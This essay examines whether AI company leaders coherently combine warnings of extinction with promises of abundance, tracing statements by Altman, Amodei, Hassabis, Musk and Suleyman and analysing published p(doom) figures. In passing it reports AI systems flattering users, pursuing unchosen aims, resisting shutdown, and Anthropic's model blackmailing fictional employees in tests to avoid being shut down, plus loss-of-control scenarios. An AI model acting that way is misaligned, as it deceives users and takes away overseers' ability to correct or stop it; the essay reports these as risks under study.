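# AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe and promises of abundance: are they coherent?

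## The 2023 extinction statement and the question it raises

The heads of the leading AI companies have warned that the technology they build could kill or disempower humanity, and they have promised that it will cure most diseases and make everyone rich. The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The signers want the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

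More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction statement by the day of its release. Three of them ran leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, remarked that their position was unusual because they were calling a technology gravely dangerous and asking for tighter regulation of it while, in many cases, racing to build it faster than their competitors. That raises the question of whether one person can consistently hold both the warning of catastrophe and the promise of abundance, and whether someone who holds both should be building the technology at all.

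### Who signed, and what signing meant

The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so there is little doubt that the three chief executives meant to sign. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, also signed, as did Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks.

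Several similarly prominent company heads are missing. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and was setting up the AI company xAI that year, did not sign. TNW's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) lists him as a notable absentee, given his long record of warnings. The press release also notes that no leader of Meta had signed, so its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not. The names that the Center for AI Safety displays beneath the statement do not include Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia or Sundar Pichai of Google.

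But a missing name is weak evidence of what someone believes. Musk had already warned that AI could destroy civilisation, as TNW recalled, and Pichai had admitted that its dangers kept him up at night. Staff also signed at companies whose chiefs did not, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, two co-founders of Musk's xAI, and a couple of Meta employees.

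Signing committed a person to fairly little. The statement contains no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 could sign it, as could someone who expects extinction. Signers could also believe that AI may do a great deal of good.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he kept the text short to unite experts who disagree about particular risks and remedies. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, explained less charitably that company heads liked the lack of detail because it promoted the power of their technology without calling for anything that might limit their options later. The two explanations are compatible, since a text vague enough to unite experts is also easy for a chief executive to sign. Under either explanation, signing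 the statement does not by itself contradict a promise of abundance, so any contradiction has to come from what the signers said and did elsewhere.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Readers easily confuse the extinction statement with a much more demanding letter from two months earlier, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter was dated 22 March, and newspapers reported on it a week later. Its signers called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue,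 according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

Musk did sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. Few of them worked at the leading laboratories. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Pichai called the pause a collective action problem, in which nobody gains by acting alone, and thought the drafters had probably meant to start a conversation. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Musk himself had not expected anyone to agree to the pause.

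Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, while Musk did the reverse. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, the company behind a popular image generator, signed both. The texts differed in what they required of companies, which affects how much we can infer about belief from a signature. A leading laboratory that complied with the pause letter would have given up half a year of its most important work, while the extinction statement required nothing of any particular company.

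Even the people who wanted a halt combined their warning with a promise. The Future of Life Institute wrote that humanity could have a "flourishing future" with AI and enjoy a long "AI summer" using the powerful systems it already had. People who sell AI are therefore not the only ones who say it could bring both great danger and great benefit.

### The terms of the dispute

The most extreme warnings, and many of the grandest promises, concern **superintelligence**, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program beats people only at chess, but a superintelligent system would also beat the best physicists at physics and the best campaign managers at winning elections. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* notes that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building such a system within about a decade. It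 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

**Alignment** means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and training can produce a system that scores well for the wrong reasons. As a result, a chatbot may flatter its users, and many researchers fear that a superintelligence could pursue an aim nobody chose and resist attempts to switch it off. Even a well-aligned system could be dangerous, because people could misuse it. The Future of Life Institute pointed to a 2022 case in which researchers showed that a model meant to generate medicines could generate new biochemical weapons.

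A **catastrophe** is an outcome that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. Extinction is the extreme case, and the only one named in the 2023 statement. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose the power to decide anything important.

**Abundance** is the promised state in which AI makes goods, energy, medicine and knowledge cheap and plentiful for everyone. The promise is sometimes conditional. In *Behind the Curtain*, a 2024 Axios column, Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%, and adds that if it does not, "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great." Promising abundance if the risks are handled claims much less than promising that abundance is coming, so it matters which promise a leader has made.

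### Three readings

Someone who issues both the warning and the promise may simply be uncertain about which will come true. A surgeon can say without contradiction that an operation will probably cure a patient and might kill her. On this reading, the warning and the promise describe different possible outcomes in one forecast, and both are so large because both assume that AI will be enormously powerful.

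Or the leader may be inconsistent, either by saying things that cannot all be true or by acting against what he says. Building something as fast as possible while warning that it might kill everyone seems the clearest case. TNW added that cynics could point to the many people who sounded the alarm and also resisted regulation that would hurt their businesses. The record on this from May 2023 is mixed. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that month that the risks were serious enough for government to intervene, and he supported making developers of the largest models register for a licence.

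The remaining possibility is that a leader changed his mind. If he gave the warning in 2023 and the promise in 2026, it is unfair to treat them as if he made them at the same time, because he may have learned something in between. The dates of the statements therefore matter, as does any reason he gave for the change.

These readings can be combined. A leader could have been honestly uncertain in 2023 and inconsistent three years later, and different readings may fit Altman and Amodei. All three readings assume the speaker is sincere. Some critics instead regard the warnings as a form of advertising, a separate charge that needs its own evidence.

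### Kinds of coherence

"Inconsistent" is too blunt a word to decide between the readings, because people can be consistent in one respect and not in another.

A person has *coherence of belief* if everything they say at one time can follow from one consistent set of probabilities. The most important rule is that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. Catastrophe and abundance for everyone are mutually exclusive, at least over the same period, though a rich world could still suffer a catastrophe later. So someone who puts catastrophe at 20% can put abundance at 80% at most. They can also coherently think abundance is 90% likely if the world avoids catastrophe. The overall probability of abundance is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the remaining 8% covers futures with neither catastrophe nor abundance.

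What the same person cannot do is keep the 20% and announce that abundance is 95% likely. Philosophers often illustrate this kind of fault with bets. At those odds it would seem fair to pay 95 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if abundance arrives, and 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if catastrophe does. The buyer has then spent $1.15 on a pair of tickets that can never pay more than a dollar between them. (There might be nobody around to collect on the second ticket, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.)

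Coherence is a low standard that anyone who speaks vaguely will meet. Altman's view, as Axios summarised it, was that AI will probably be great but that people must take care not to destroy humanity. Many different estimates of AI's risks and benefits would fit that view, and beliefs can be coherent but still badly wrong.

*Coherence of belief and action* is more demanding. It holds when a person's actions make sense given their stated probabilities and values and the alternatives they face. Hinton thought a pause made little sense because the research would go ahead in China anyway, and the Future of Life Institute suspected that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. Someone in that position might prefer that everybody stop, but still prefer building the technology to being the only one who stops. Building while warning can therefore be coherent,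 depending on what the builder thinks would happen otherwise and whether they also do what that justification requires, such as supporting a halt that also binds their rivals.

A change in stated belief has *coherence over time* if new evidence or argument can explain it. People who have paid attention since 2023 need not give exactly the same estimate today. A large shift is suspicious if the speaker gives no reason for it, or gives one too weak to move an honest forecaster that far.

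A further question is whether legislators, investors, employees and the public hear the same forecast. A person can hold consistent beliefs and still tell each audience only the part that suits the occasion. The extinction statement is evidence that such differences between audiences existed, since Hendrycks described it to Roose as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

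A hypothetical chief executive, Jones, shows how someone can pass one of these tests and fail another. In 2024 she tells a parliamentary committee that she puts catastrophe at 15%, abundance at 75% and something in between at 10%. These probabilities total 100%, so she passes the test of belief. She adds that no benefit could justify running a risk above 5%, and that her company is two years ahead of every rival. The following week she orders the training of a much larger model, the kind she had warned about, with no extra safety work. That makes no sense given her own estimates and values, so she fails the test of action. The same order might have been defensible if she had said that a careless competitor was a month behind her.

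In 2026 Jones lowers her estimate of catastrophe to 4%, after outside researchers publish a reliable way to detect hidden aims in AI systems. She had said two years earlier that she was waiting for this result, so the change is coherent. That autumn she tells investors that abundance is coming and leaves out the 4%. Her private beliefs may still be coherent, but the investors have not heard the forecast she would give the committee.

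## What each leader has warned and promised

The dates of AI leaders' warnings and promises matter. If leaders first warned of doom and turned to utopia once they had something to sell, as a common story has it, a change of mind or of interests could explain why their claims differ. But a change of mind can't explain why a leader makes both claims in the same essay or interview.

### Altman from 2015 to 2023

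In early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He meant the most severe threat, since he thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but much less likely to kill everyone.

Altman argued that an AI system indifferent to people might wipe them out while pursuing the goal its developers gave it, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. Most goals are easier to reach with resources that people are using, and many are easier to reach if the system stays in existence. He also pointed to **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. This means progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". He did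 not know whether that was ten or a hundred years away, and he wrote that surviving it "may not be possible" for humanity.

The promise is in part two, which a reader later reposted with part one as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. Most of part two is a plan for regulation. Altman wanted governments to monitor companies developing such systems, consider requiring human approval for each round of self-improvement, and pay for safety research. Near the end he described an "obvious upside case", in which the technology solves many of humanity's serious problems, but he thought this was "not the default case". He also imagined people uploading themselves into computers and living forever.

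Altman made the warning and the promise together, and he said which way he leaned. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario [Amodei]", so Amodei had seen both halves of the argument before either man ran an AI company.

Altman's most quoted remark came a few months later, in an interview at Airbnb's Open Air conference. He said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that people would build some "great companies" before then. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, took this as a blunt statement of concern, and noted that Altman also said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president. According to TechRadar's 2026 retrospective, *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world*, he was joking. The remark does sound like a joke, and it doesn't show how likely he thought catastrophe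 was, but it matches what he had written in earnest that year. Promising "great companies" is also promising much less than abundance, since such companies might benefit only their owners.

By March 2021 Altman was chief executive of OpenAI and his emphasis had reversed. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) forecast that AI would create "phenomenal wealth". The title refers to the rule that computer chips double in power for the same price about every two years. He reasoned that because labour makes up much of the cost of most goods, prices would fall towards the cost of running the machines if software and robots did the work. He asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost about $390 after 20 years.

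Altman also proposed a way to share the gains. The United States would tax large companies and privately held land at 2.5% of their value each year and distribute the proceeds to all adults. American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and the land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both values would double within a decade and that the tax would reduce them by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. The tax would then raise $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. For companies, that doubling is no faster than the growth he considered normal over the past century. AI matters to this calculation mainly because it would make the $13,500 buy more, though he thought it could also raise the payment.

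Altman did warn in the essay that most people will end up worse off if public policy does not adapt, but his concern was inequality, and he did not mention extinction. He had written in 2015 that recursive self-improvement was a reason why things "could get out of control very quickly", but in 2021 he treated the same mechanism, a "recursive loop of innovation" in which smart machines help people make smarter ones, as a reason to expect the wealth sooner.

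Of Altman's statements in these years, this one comes closest to saying that abundance is coming whatever happens. He did write that there would be enough for everyone "if we as a society manage it responsibly", but by that he mostly meant taxation. He gave no hint that the machines themselves might be the problem, and he didn't mention the default case from the 2015 posts.

Altman may have left out extinction because he was writing about tax policy, rather than because he had stopped worrying about it. The first explanation fits better with what he said next.

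On 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman spoke at a venture-capital event in San Francisco. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, quotes him as saying that the good case is "just so unbelievably good that you sound like a crazy person talking about it". The worst case, he added, "is lights-out for all of us". In a longer extract in the newsletter Smoking Robot, he imagined a good case with AI helping humanity to discover more in one year than in the previous 70,000, sending probes across the universe, and bringing "unbelievable abundance".

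In the extract, Altman calls extinction "the bad case", where Bove's version has "worst". *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* also has "bad". The difference matters because almost any technology has a terrible worst case, while "the bad case" sounds more like the counterpart of the good one, and so like something he took fairly seriously. He went on to say that it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work.

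His emphasis had shifted a little. He said he was more worried in the short term about "accidental misuse" of a powerful system than about an AI that wakes up and decides to be evil, though his 2015 posts had also covered misuse and dismissed the evil machine of science fiction. More notably, in 2015 he had told readers that the good outcome was not the default, while in this exchange he described the good and bad cases without ranking them. Four months later he signed the extinction statement, which does not rank them either.

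### Amodei's two essays

Amodei has written one long essay on AI's promise and a later one on its risks. The first, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), is about what the world might look like "if everything goes right". He began it by denying that he was a pessimist. He wrote that he focused on risks because they were "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future.

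The essay concerns what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. It could run as millions of copies, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected its greatest benefits in biology, where he guessed that so much added talent could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold. He argued that biology makes about one of these discoveries a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that they drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that talent counts for more than luck. Many also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

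He did not expect it to rise a hundredfold, because cells take time to grow and patients take time to respond to drugs. But even a tenfold increase would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. On that basis, he suggested that medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also thought most mental illness was probably curable.

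Amodei was much less confident outside medicine. He called annual growth of 20% in the developing world "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy or peace, and wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy was "perhaps not even likely". By the end of the essay, he was unsure whether the world he had described was realistic.

Everything Amodei promises in "Machines of Loving Grace" depends on AI being aligned. When listing what limits progress, he observes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and adds in brackets that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He assumes alignment to see what follows from it, so a reader cannot tell from the 150-year lifespan how likely he thinks anyone is to reach it.

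The warning followed 15 months later. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" that would test whether it was mature enough to handle the power it was about to receive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January.

This time Amodei treated the country of geniuses as a security threat. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million geniuses appear somewhere in about 2027, and to decide what to worry about. The geniuses might have their own aims and overpower everyone else. They might obey a terrorist who wants help making a biological weapon, or a dictator who wants to rule the world. Even if they were peaceful, they might put vast numbers of people out of work. They might also change the world so fast that something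 else went badly wrong.

Amodei's argument about terrorists shows how a benefit can turn into a danger. He reasoned that the people now able to release a plague are mostly highly trained biologists with careers to lose, and hardly any of them want to, while the people who do want to kill at random mostly lack the skill. An AI that gives everybody expert help removes that protection. In the same passage, he acknowledged that such help would also be wonderful for a student or a patient.

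He took a middle position on machines with aims of their own, calling misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" but not a probable outcome. He thought people who say AI systems will inevitably seek power were mistaking a vague conceptual argument for proof. He also rejected the view that training AI systems to follow instructions keeps them from going wrong, because in laboratory tests Anthropic's own model had sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. If people act decisively and carefully, he wrote, "our odds are good".

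Amodei's two essays each treat AI's benefits and risks as parts of the same view. In 2024 he said that he and Anthropic would probably continue, overall, to talk a lot about risks. In 2026 he described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had got through its adolescence, "where the risks had been addressed". He repeated his definition of powerful AI almost word for word, so his hopes and fears were about the same kind of AI. Near the end he wrote that humanity might build the "beautiful society" of the first essay or might "succumb to slavery and destruction".

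He also thought the promised progress could itself be dangerous. For his last group of risks, he supposed that humanity had dealt with all the others and was making a century of progress in a decade. He thought longer lives and more intelligent people might then be wonderful, but attempts to make people smarter might also make them unstable or hungry for power.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei slightly misstated what he had written in 2024. He recalled having suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year "may be possible". In 2024 he had described 20% annual growth as a dream scenario for the developing world and warned that it would not happen by default. The difference does not affect his argument, but it shows how a promise can gradually lose its conditions, even when its own author repeats it.

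Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, judged in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the 2026 essay was entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and work. That seems right for the two essays, but it is fairly easy for them to be consistent, because the first mostly sets aside how likely things are to go well and the second says only that the odds are good.

### Hassabis, Musk and Suleyman

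Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010. By 2016, years before he signed the extinction statement, he was describing the company's mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. His concern about safety also predates the statement. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

More recently, Hassabis has spoken of "radical abundance". He used the phrase in April 2025 on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, where he also said that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. In the same broadcast he worried that people might use AI for harmful ends, and that the systems might become so autonomous and powerful that humans lose control of them. When he spoke of radical abundance to *Wired* that June, he made it conditional on everything going well. Amodei's promise is also conditional,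 but he has set it out in much more detail.

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, quotes him as calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and reports that he gave $10 million of his own money to study the danger.

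Musk's promises came later, but they did not replace his warnings. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, he told reporters that AI was one of the biggest threats to humanity. The next day, in a public conversation with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, he predicted that a time would come when nobody needed a job. People would then have a "universal high income", by which he meant whatever goods and services they wanted, rather than a basic payment to live on. In September 2025 Tesla published a plan that made "sustainable abundance" the company's goal, which it would pursue with AI and humanoid robots. The plan is a corporate document about products and does not discuss catastrophe, but Musk was still talking about annihilation that year and estimated its probability.

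Musk is less careful than Amodei or Hassabis to say what his promises depend on. He predicts without qualification that "a time will come when nobody needs a job." Taken literally, this conflicts with his warning about AI as a demon, unless he means only that AI leads there if it stays under control. He leaves listeners to infer that condition, which they can do because he had spoken of the threat a day earlier.

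Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argued that AI and synthetic biology would spread cheaply and quickly, as useful technologies nearly always have. If nobody contains them, the result could be a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. If governments clamp down hard enough to prevent that, they may create a surveillance state. The dilemma, in his view, is that giving up the technologies would also be disastrous, because societies need them to deal with problems such as ageing populations and climate change. Suleyman also complained of "pessimism aversion", powerful people's habit of ignoring dark forecasts because they are unpleasant.

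In November 2025 he announced that Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and always works for people. He promised expert medical diagnosis for everyone and plentiful clean energy. In the same essay he asked how anyone could contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. He had described this dilemma in the book, and by the time he wrote the essay he was also building advanced AI.

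Other prominent people in the industry promise abundance but reject warnings of catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2017 that people who drum up doomsday scenarios about AI were being "pretty irresponsible", and in a letter of July 2025 he promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone and only briefly acknowledged safety concerns. The investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* a week after the extinction statement, and dismissed the idea that AI might kill people as a category error. According to Amodei, Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly thinks that AI has nowhere to get a murderous impulse from. None of them has to reconcile a promise with a warning, which makes their position simpler but no more likely to be true. They have to explain instead how a technology could be strong enough to transform the world and yet pose no serious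 danger to it.

### Did the warnings come first?

Some of this record fits the story that AI leaders warned first and promised utopia later. Musk's warning about a demon dates from 2014 and Altman's about the greatest threat from 2015, years before either man talked at length about abundance. Ralph Losey's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* similarly describes Amodei as a scientist previously known for a cautious, even gloomy, outlook who "now speaks with optimism".

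But the story does not hold in general. Altman described an upside in 2015, promised wealth in 2021, and gave his starkest short warning in 2023, in the same answer as his grandest promise. Hassabis spoke of solving everything else long before he signed a statement about extinction. Amodei wrote his 20,000-word warning after his essay on cures, when Anthropic had far more to sell than in 2024. Within two days in November 2023, Musk called AI a threat to humanity and predicted that it would make everyone rich.

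The space given to warnings and promises did vary. Altman wrote a few sentences about the benefits in 2015 and a whole essay about them in 2021. Amodei said little about benefits before October 2024. He later explained that he thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas people could still change the risks by acting, so talking about risks did more good. He also worried that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI. If this explanation is true, his earlier silence about cures is not evidence that he didn't expect them. The explanation is convenient and came after the fact, but his return to the subject of risk in 2026 supports it.

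The most striking pairs of statements were made too close together for a change of mind to explain them. The speakers were either uncertain about the outcome or inconsistent. People can contradict themselves within a single answer, so making both claims at once does not show that the claims fit together. Whether they do depends on how likely the speaker thinks each outcome is, which most of the statements don't indicate. Altman's "not the default case" is a rare exception, and it dates from before he ran an AI company.

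The table sets the statements out in order of date.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Warning | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Musk, at MIT | AI is like summoning a demon | None in the remark |
| Early 2015 | Altman, blog posts | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Could solve many serious problems, but "not the default case" |
| Mid-2015 | Altman, conference interview | AI will probably end the world (perhaps a joke) | Great companies in the meantime |
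| By 2016 | Hassabis, on DeepMind's mission | None in the slogan | Solve intelligence, then everything else |
| March 2021 | Altman, *Moore's Law for Everything* | Most people worse off unless policy adapts | Phenomenal wealth and falling prices |
| January 2023 | Altman, interview | "Lights out for all of us" | "Unbelievable abundance" |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, extinction statement | Risk of extinction | None in the statement |
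| September 2023 | Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* | Catastrophe, or a surveillance state to prevent it | Technologies that societies cannot do without |
| November 2023 | Musk, at the British AI summit and with Sunak | One of the biggest threats to humanity | Universal high income, with no need for jobs |
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Risks stand between humanity and a good future | Most diseases defeated in 5 to 10 years, if everything goes right |
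| April 2025 | Hassabis, *60 Minutes* | Harmful use, and loss of control | Radical abundance, and perhaps the end of disease |
| September 2025 | Musk, through Tesla's plan | None in the plan | Sustainable abundance |
| November 2025 | Suleyman, on humanist superintelligence | Nobody knows how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter | Expert diagnosis for all and plentiful clean energy |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Possible "slavery and destruction" | A "beautiful society" if humanity passes the test |

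## What the published probabilities of catastrophe mean

Most of the leaders' warnings and promises come without odds, but Amodei and Musk have each given a percentage chance of things going wrong. People in the industry call a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe a **p(doom)**. These figures are of limited help in checking whether the leaders' claims are coherent. Probabilities have to add up, but speakers disagree about what counts as doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

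### The figures and the refusals

Amodei gave an early figure on 10 July 2023, when a journalist at a conference in Utah asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he guessed things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". Amodei did not say what "this" was, but he had just sorted AI's dangers into bias and misinformation in the short term, dangerous uses of science and biology in the medium term, and systems too autonomous to stop in the long term, with existential risk at the extreme end. He can hardly have meant bias and misinformation, which he described as problems people already faced. The figure might cover both the medium-term and long-term dangers, or only the long-term ones.

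That October, Amodei gave a wider range on a podcast, the Logan Bartlett Show. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, counting both failures of AI models and misuse by people or countries. Journalists have since used the range for other outcomes. In a 2025 column, Axios treated it as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". In June 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg described it to Amodei as a chance of "civilizational collapse", and he did not correct her, according to a transcript from the service Cockatoo. The two descriptions differ greatly, since people can survive the collapse of a civilisation and rebuild.

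His best-known number, 25%, dates from September 2025 and needs a closer look further on.

Musk's figures have often reached the public through other people. Axios wrote in 2025 that he had put the risk of AI destroying the world as high as 20%. In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI destroying humanity (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026). *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Musk's estimate as 10 to 30% in a table.

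Musk gave the newest figure himself, in an interview of 23 September 2026 with the finance channel of China's state broadcaster, 央视财经 (2026). The interviewer asked what ordinary life would be like in ten years, with a billion humanoid robots in the world. Musk said he would concentrate on the optimistic future, which he put at 90%, but that nobody should ignore the 10% risk of being "replaced". The published text is in Chinese and he presumably spoke English, so "replaced" may not have been his exact word. He can't have meant only that robots would replace people at work, because robots also do the work in his optimistic future.

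Other leaders have avoided percentages. Shendruk's table lists only ">0%" for Altman, which rules out only zero. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no p(doom) because a number would imply precision that nobody has, but that the risk was definitely above zero and probably not negligible. His colleague Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also signed the extinction statement. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, asked her in August 2026 how likely extinction was. She said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing.

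| Date | Speaker and setting | Figure | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei, Fortune conference | 10% or 20% | "This will go wrong" | Not stated |
| October 2023 | Amodei, podcast | 10 to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Not stated |
| July 2025 | Hassabis, podcast | Above zero | Doom | Not stated |
| September 2025 | Amodei, Axios summit | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
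| June 2026 | Amodei, not disputing Bloomberg's figure | 10 to 25% | "Civilizational collapse" | Not stated |
| August 2026 | Ibrahim, to Fortune | "Not zero" | Extinction | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Musk, according to Cruz | 10 to 20% | AI destroys humanity | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Musk, Chinese television | 10% | Humans "replaced" | Perhaps ten years |

### An event, a date and a condition

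To compare two of these probabilities, we need to know which event each speaker meant, by what date, and what they assumed about the world in the meantime.

Musk's case shows how much it matters which event a probability refers to. He spoke to *The Economist* two months before the Chinese interview. In *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, Novak (2026) reports that Musk expected humans to no longer be in charge of the world in ten years, but also an age in which "anyone can have anything they think of". According to DoNews' *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026), the interviewer also asked whether he still saw a 10 to 20% risk of killer robots ending civilisation, and he did not deny the danger.

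Musk seems to expect that people will lose control of the world and live very well in it. His 10% must then refer to something worse, such as human extinction. But many people who worry about AI count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if everyone is comfortable. By their definition, Musk's p(doom) is far above 10%, because loss of control is the outcome he expects. His beliefs may be consistent, but he and a researcher who puts loss of control at 10% disagree enormously even though they give the same number.

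Dates matter almost as much. Suppose that Ann puts extinction at 10% by 2036 and Bob puts it at 10% by 2100. If the risk is the same every year, Ann's estimate implies a risk of about 1.05% a year, since ten years at that rate leave a 90% chance of survival. Bob's implies about 0.14% a year. If Ann's yearly risk continued until 2100, the total would come to about 54%. (She need not expect that. She might think the next decade is the dangerous one, and that humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through.)

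Amodei's figures have no date, so a reader cannot tell whether he is more like Ann or Bob. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was more exact. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). Shendruk quoted this estimate correctly but then restated it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which shortens Hubinger's decade to about four years.

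The remaining ambiguity is whether an estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving. Someone might think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If we ignore other routes to catastrophe, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. This person could truthfully answer "30%" or "15%", depending on whether the questioner assumes superintelligence will arrive. Axios seemed to assume this in its 2025 column, which defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity.

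The meaning of an estimate also depends on whether it allows for people's efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Pichai told Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios, but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". According to Axios, he argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. He was distinguishing the danger if nobody does much from the danger that will remain once people have acted. Other leaders rarely make that distinction. When Amodei said in 2023 that it was "incumbent on us" to make sure things did not go wrong, he may have meant that good work would lower his estimate of 10 or 20%, or he may have already allowed for that work in the estimate.

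### What Amodei's 25% covers

Amodei gave the 25% figure at an Axios summit in Washington on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, asked for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

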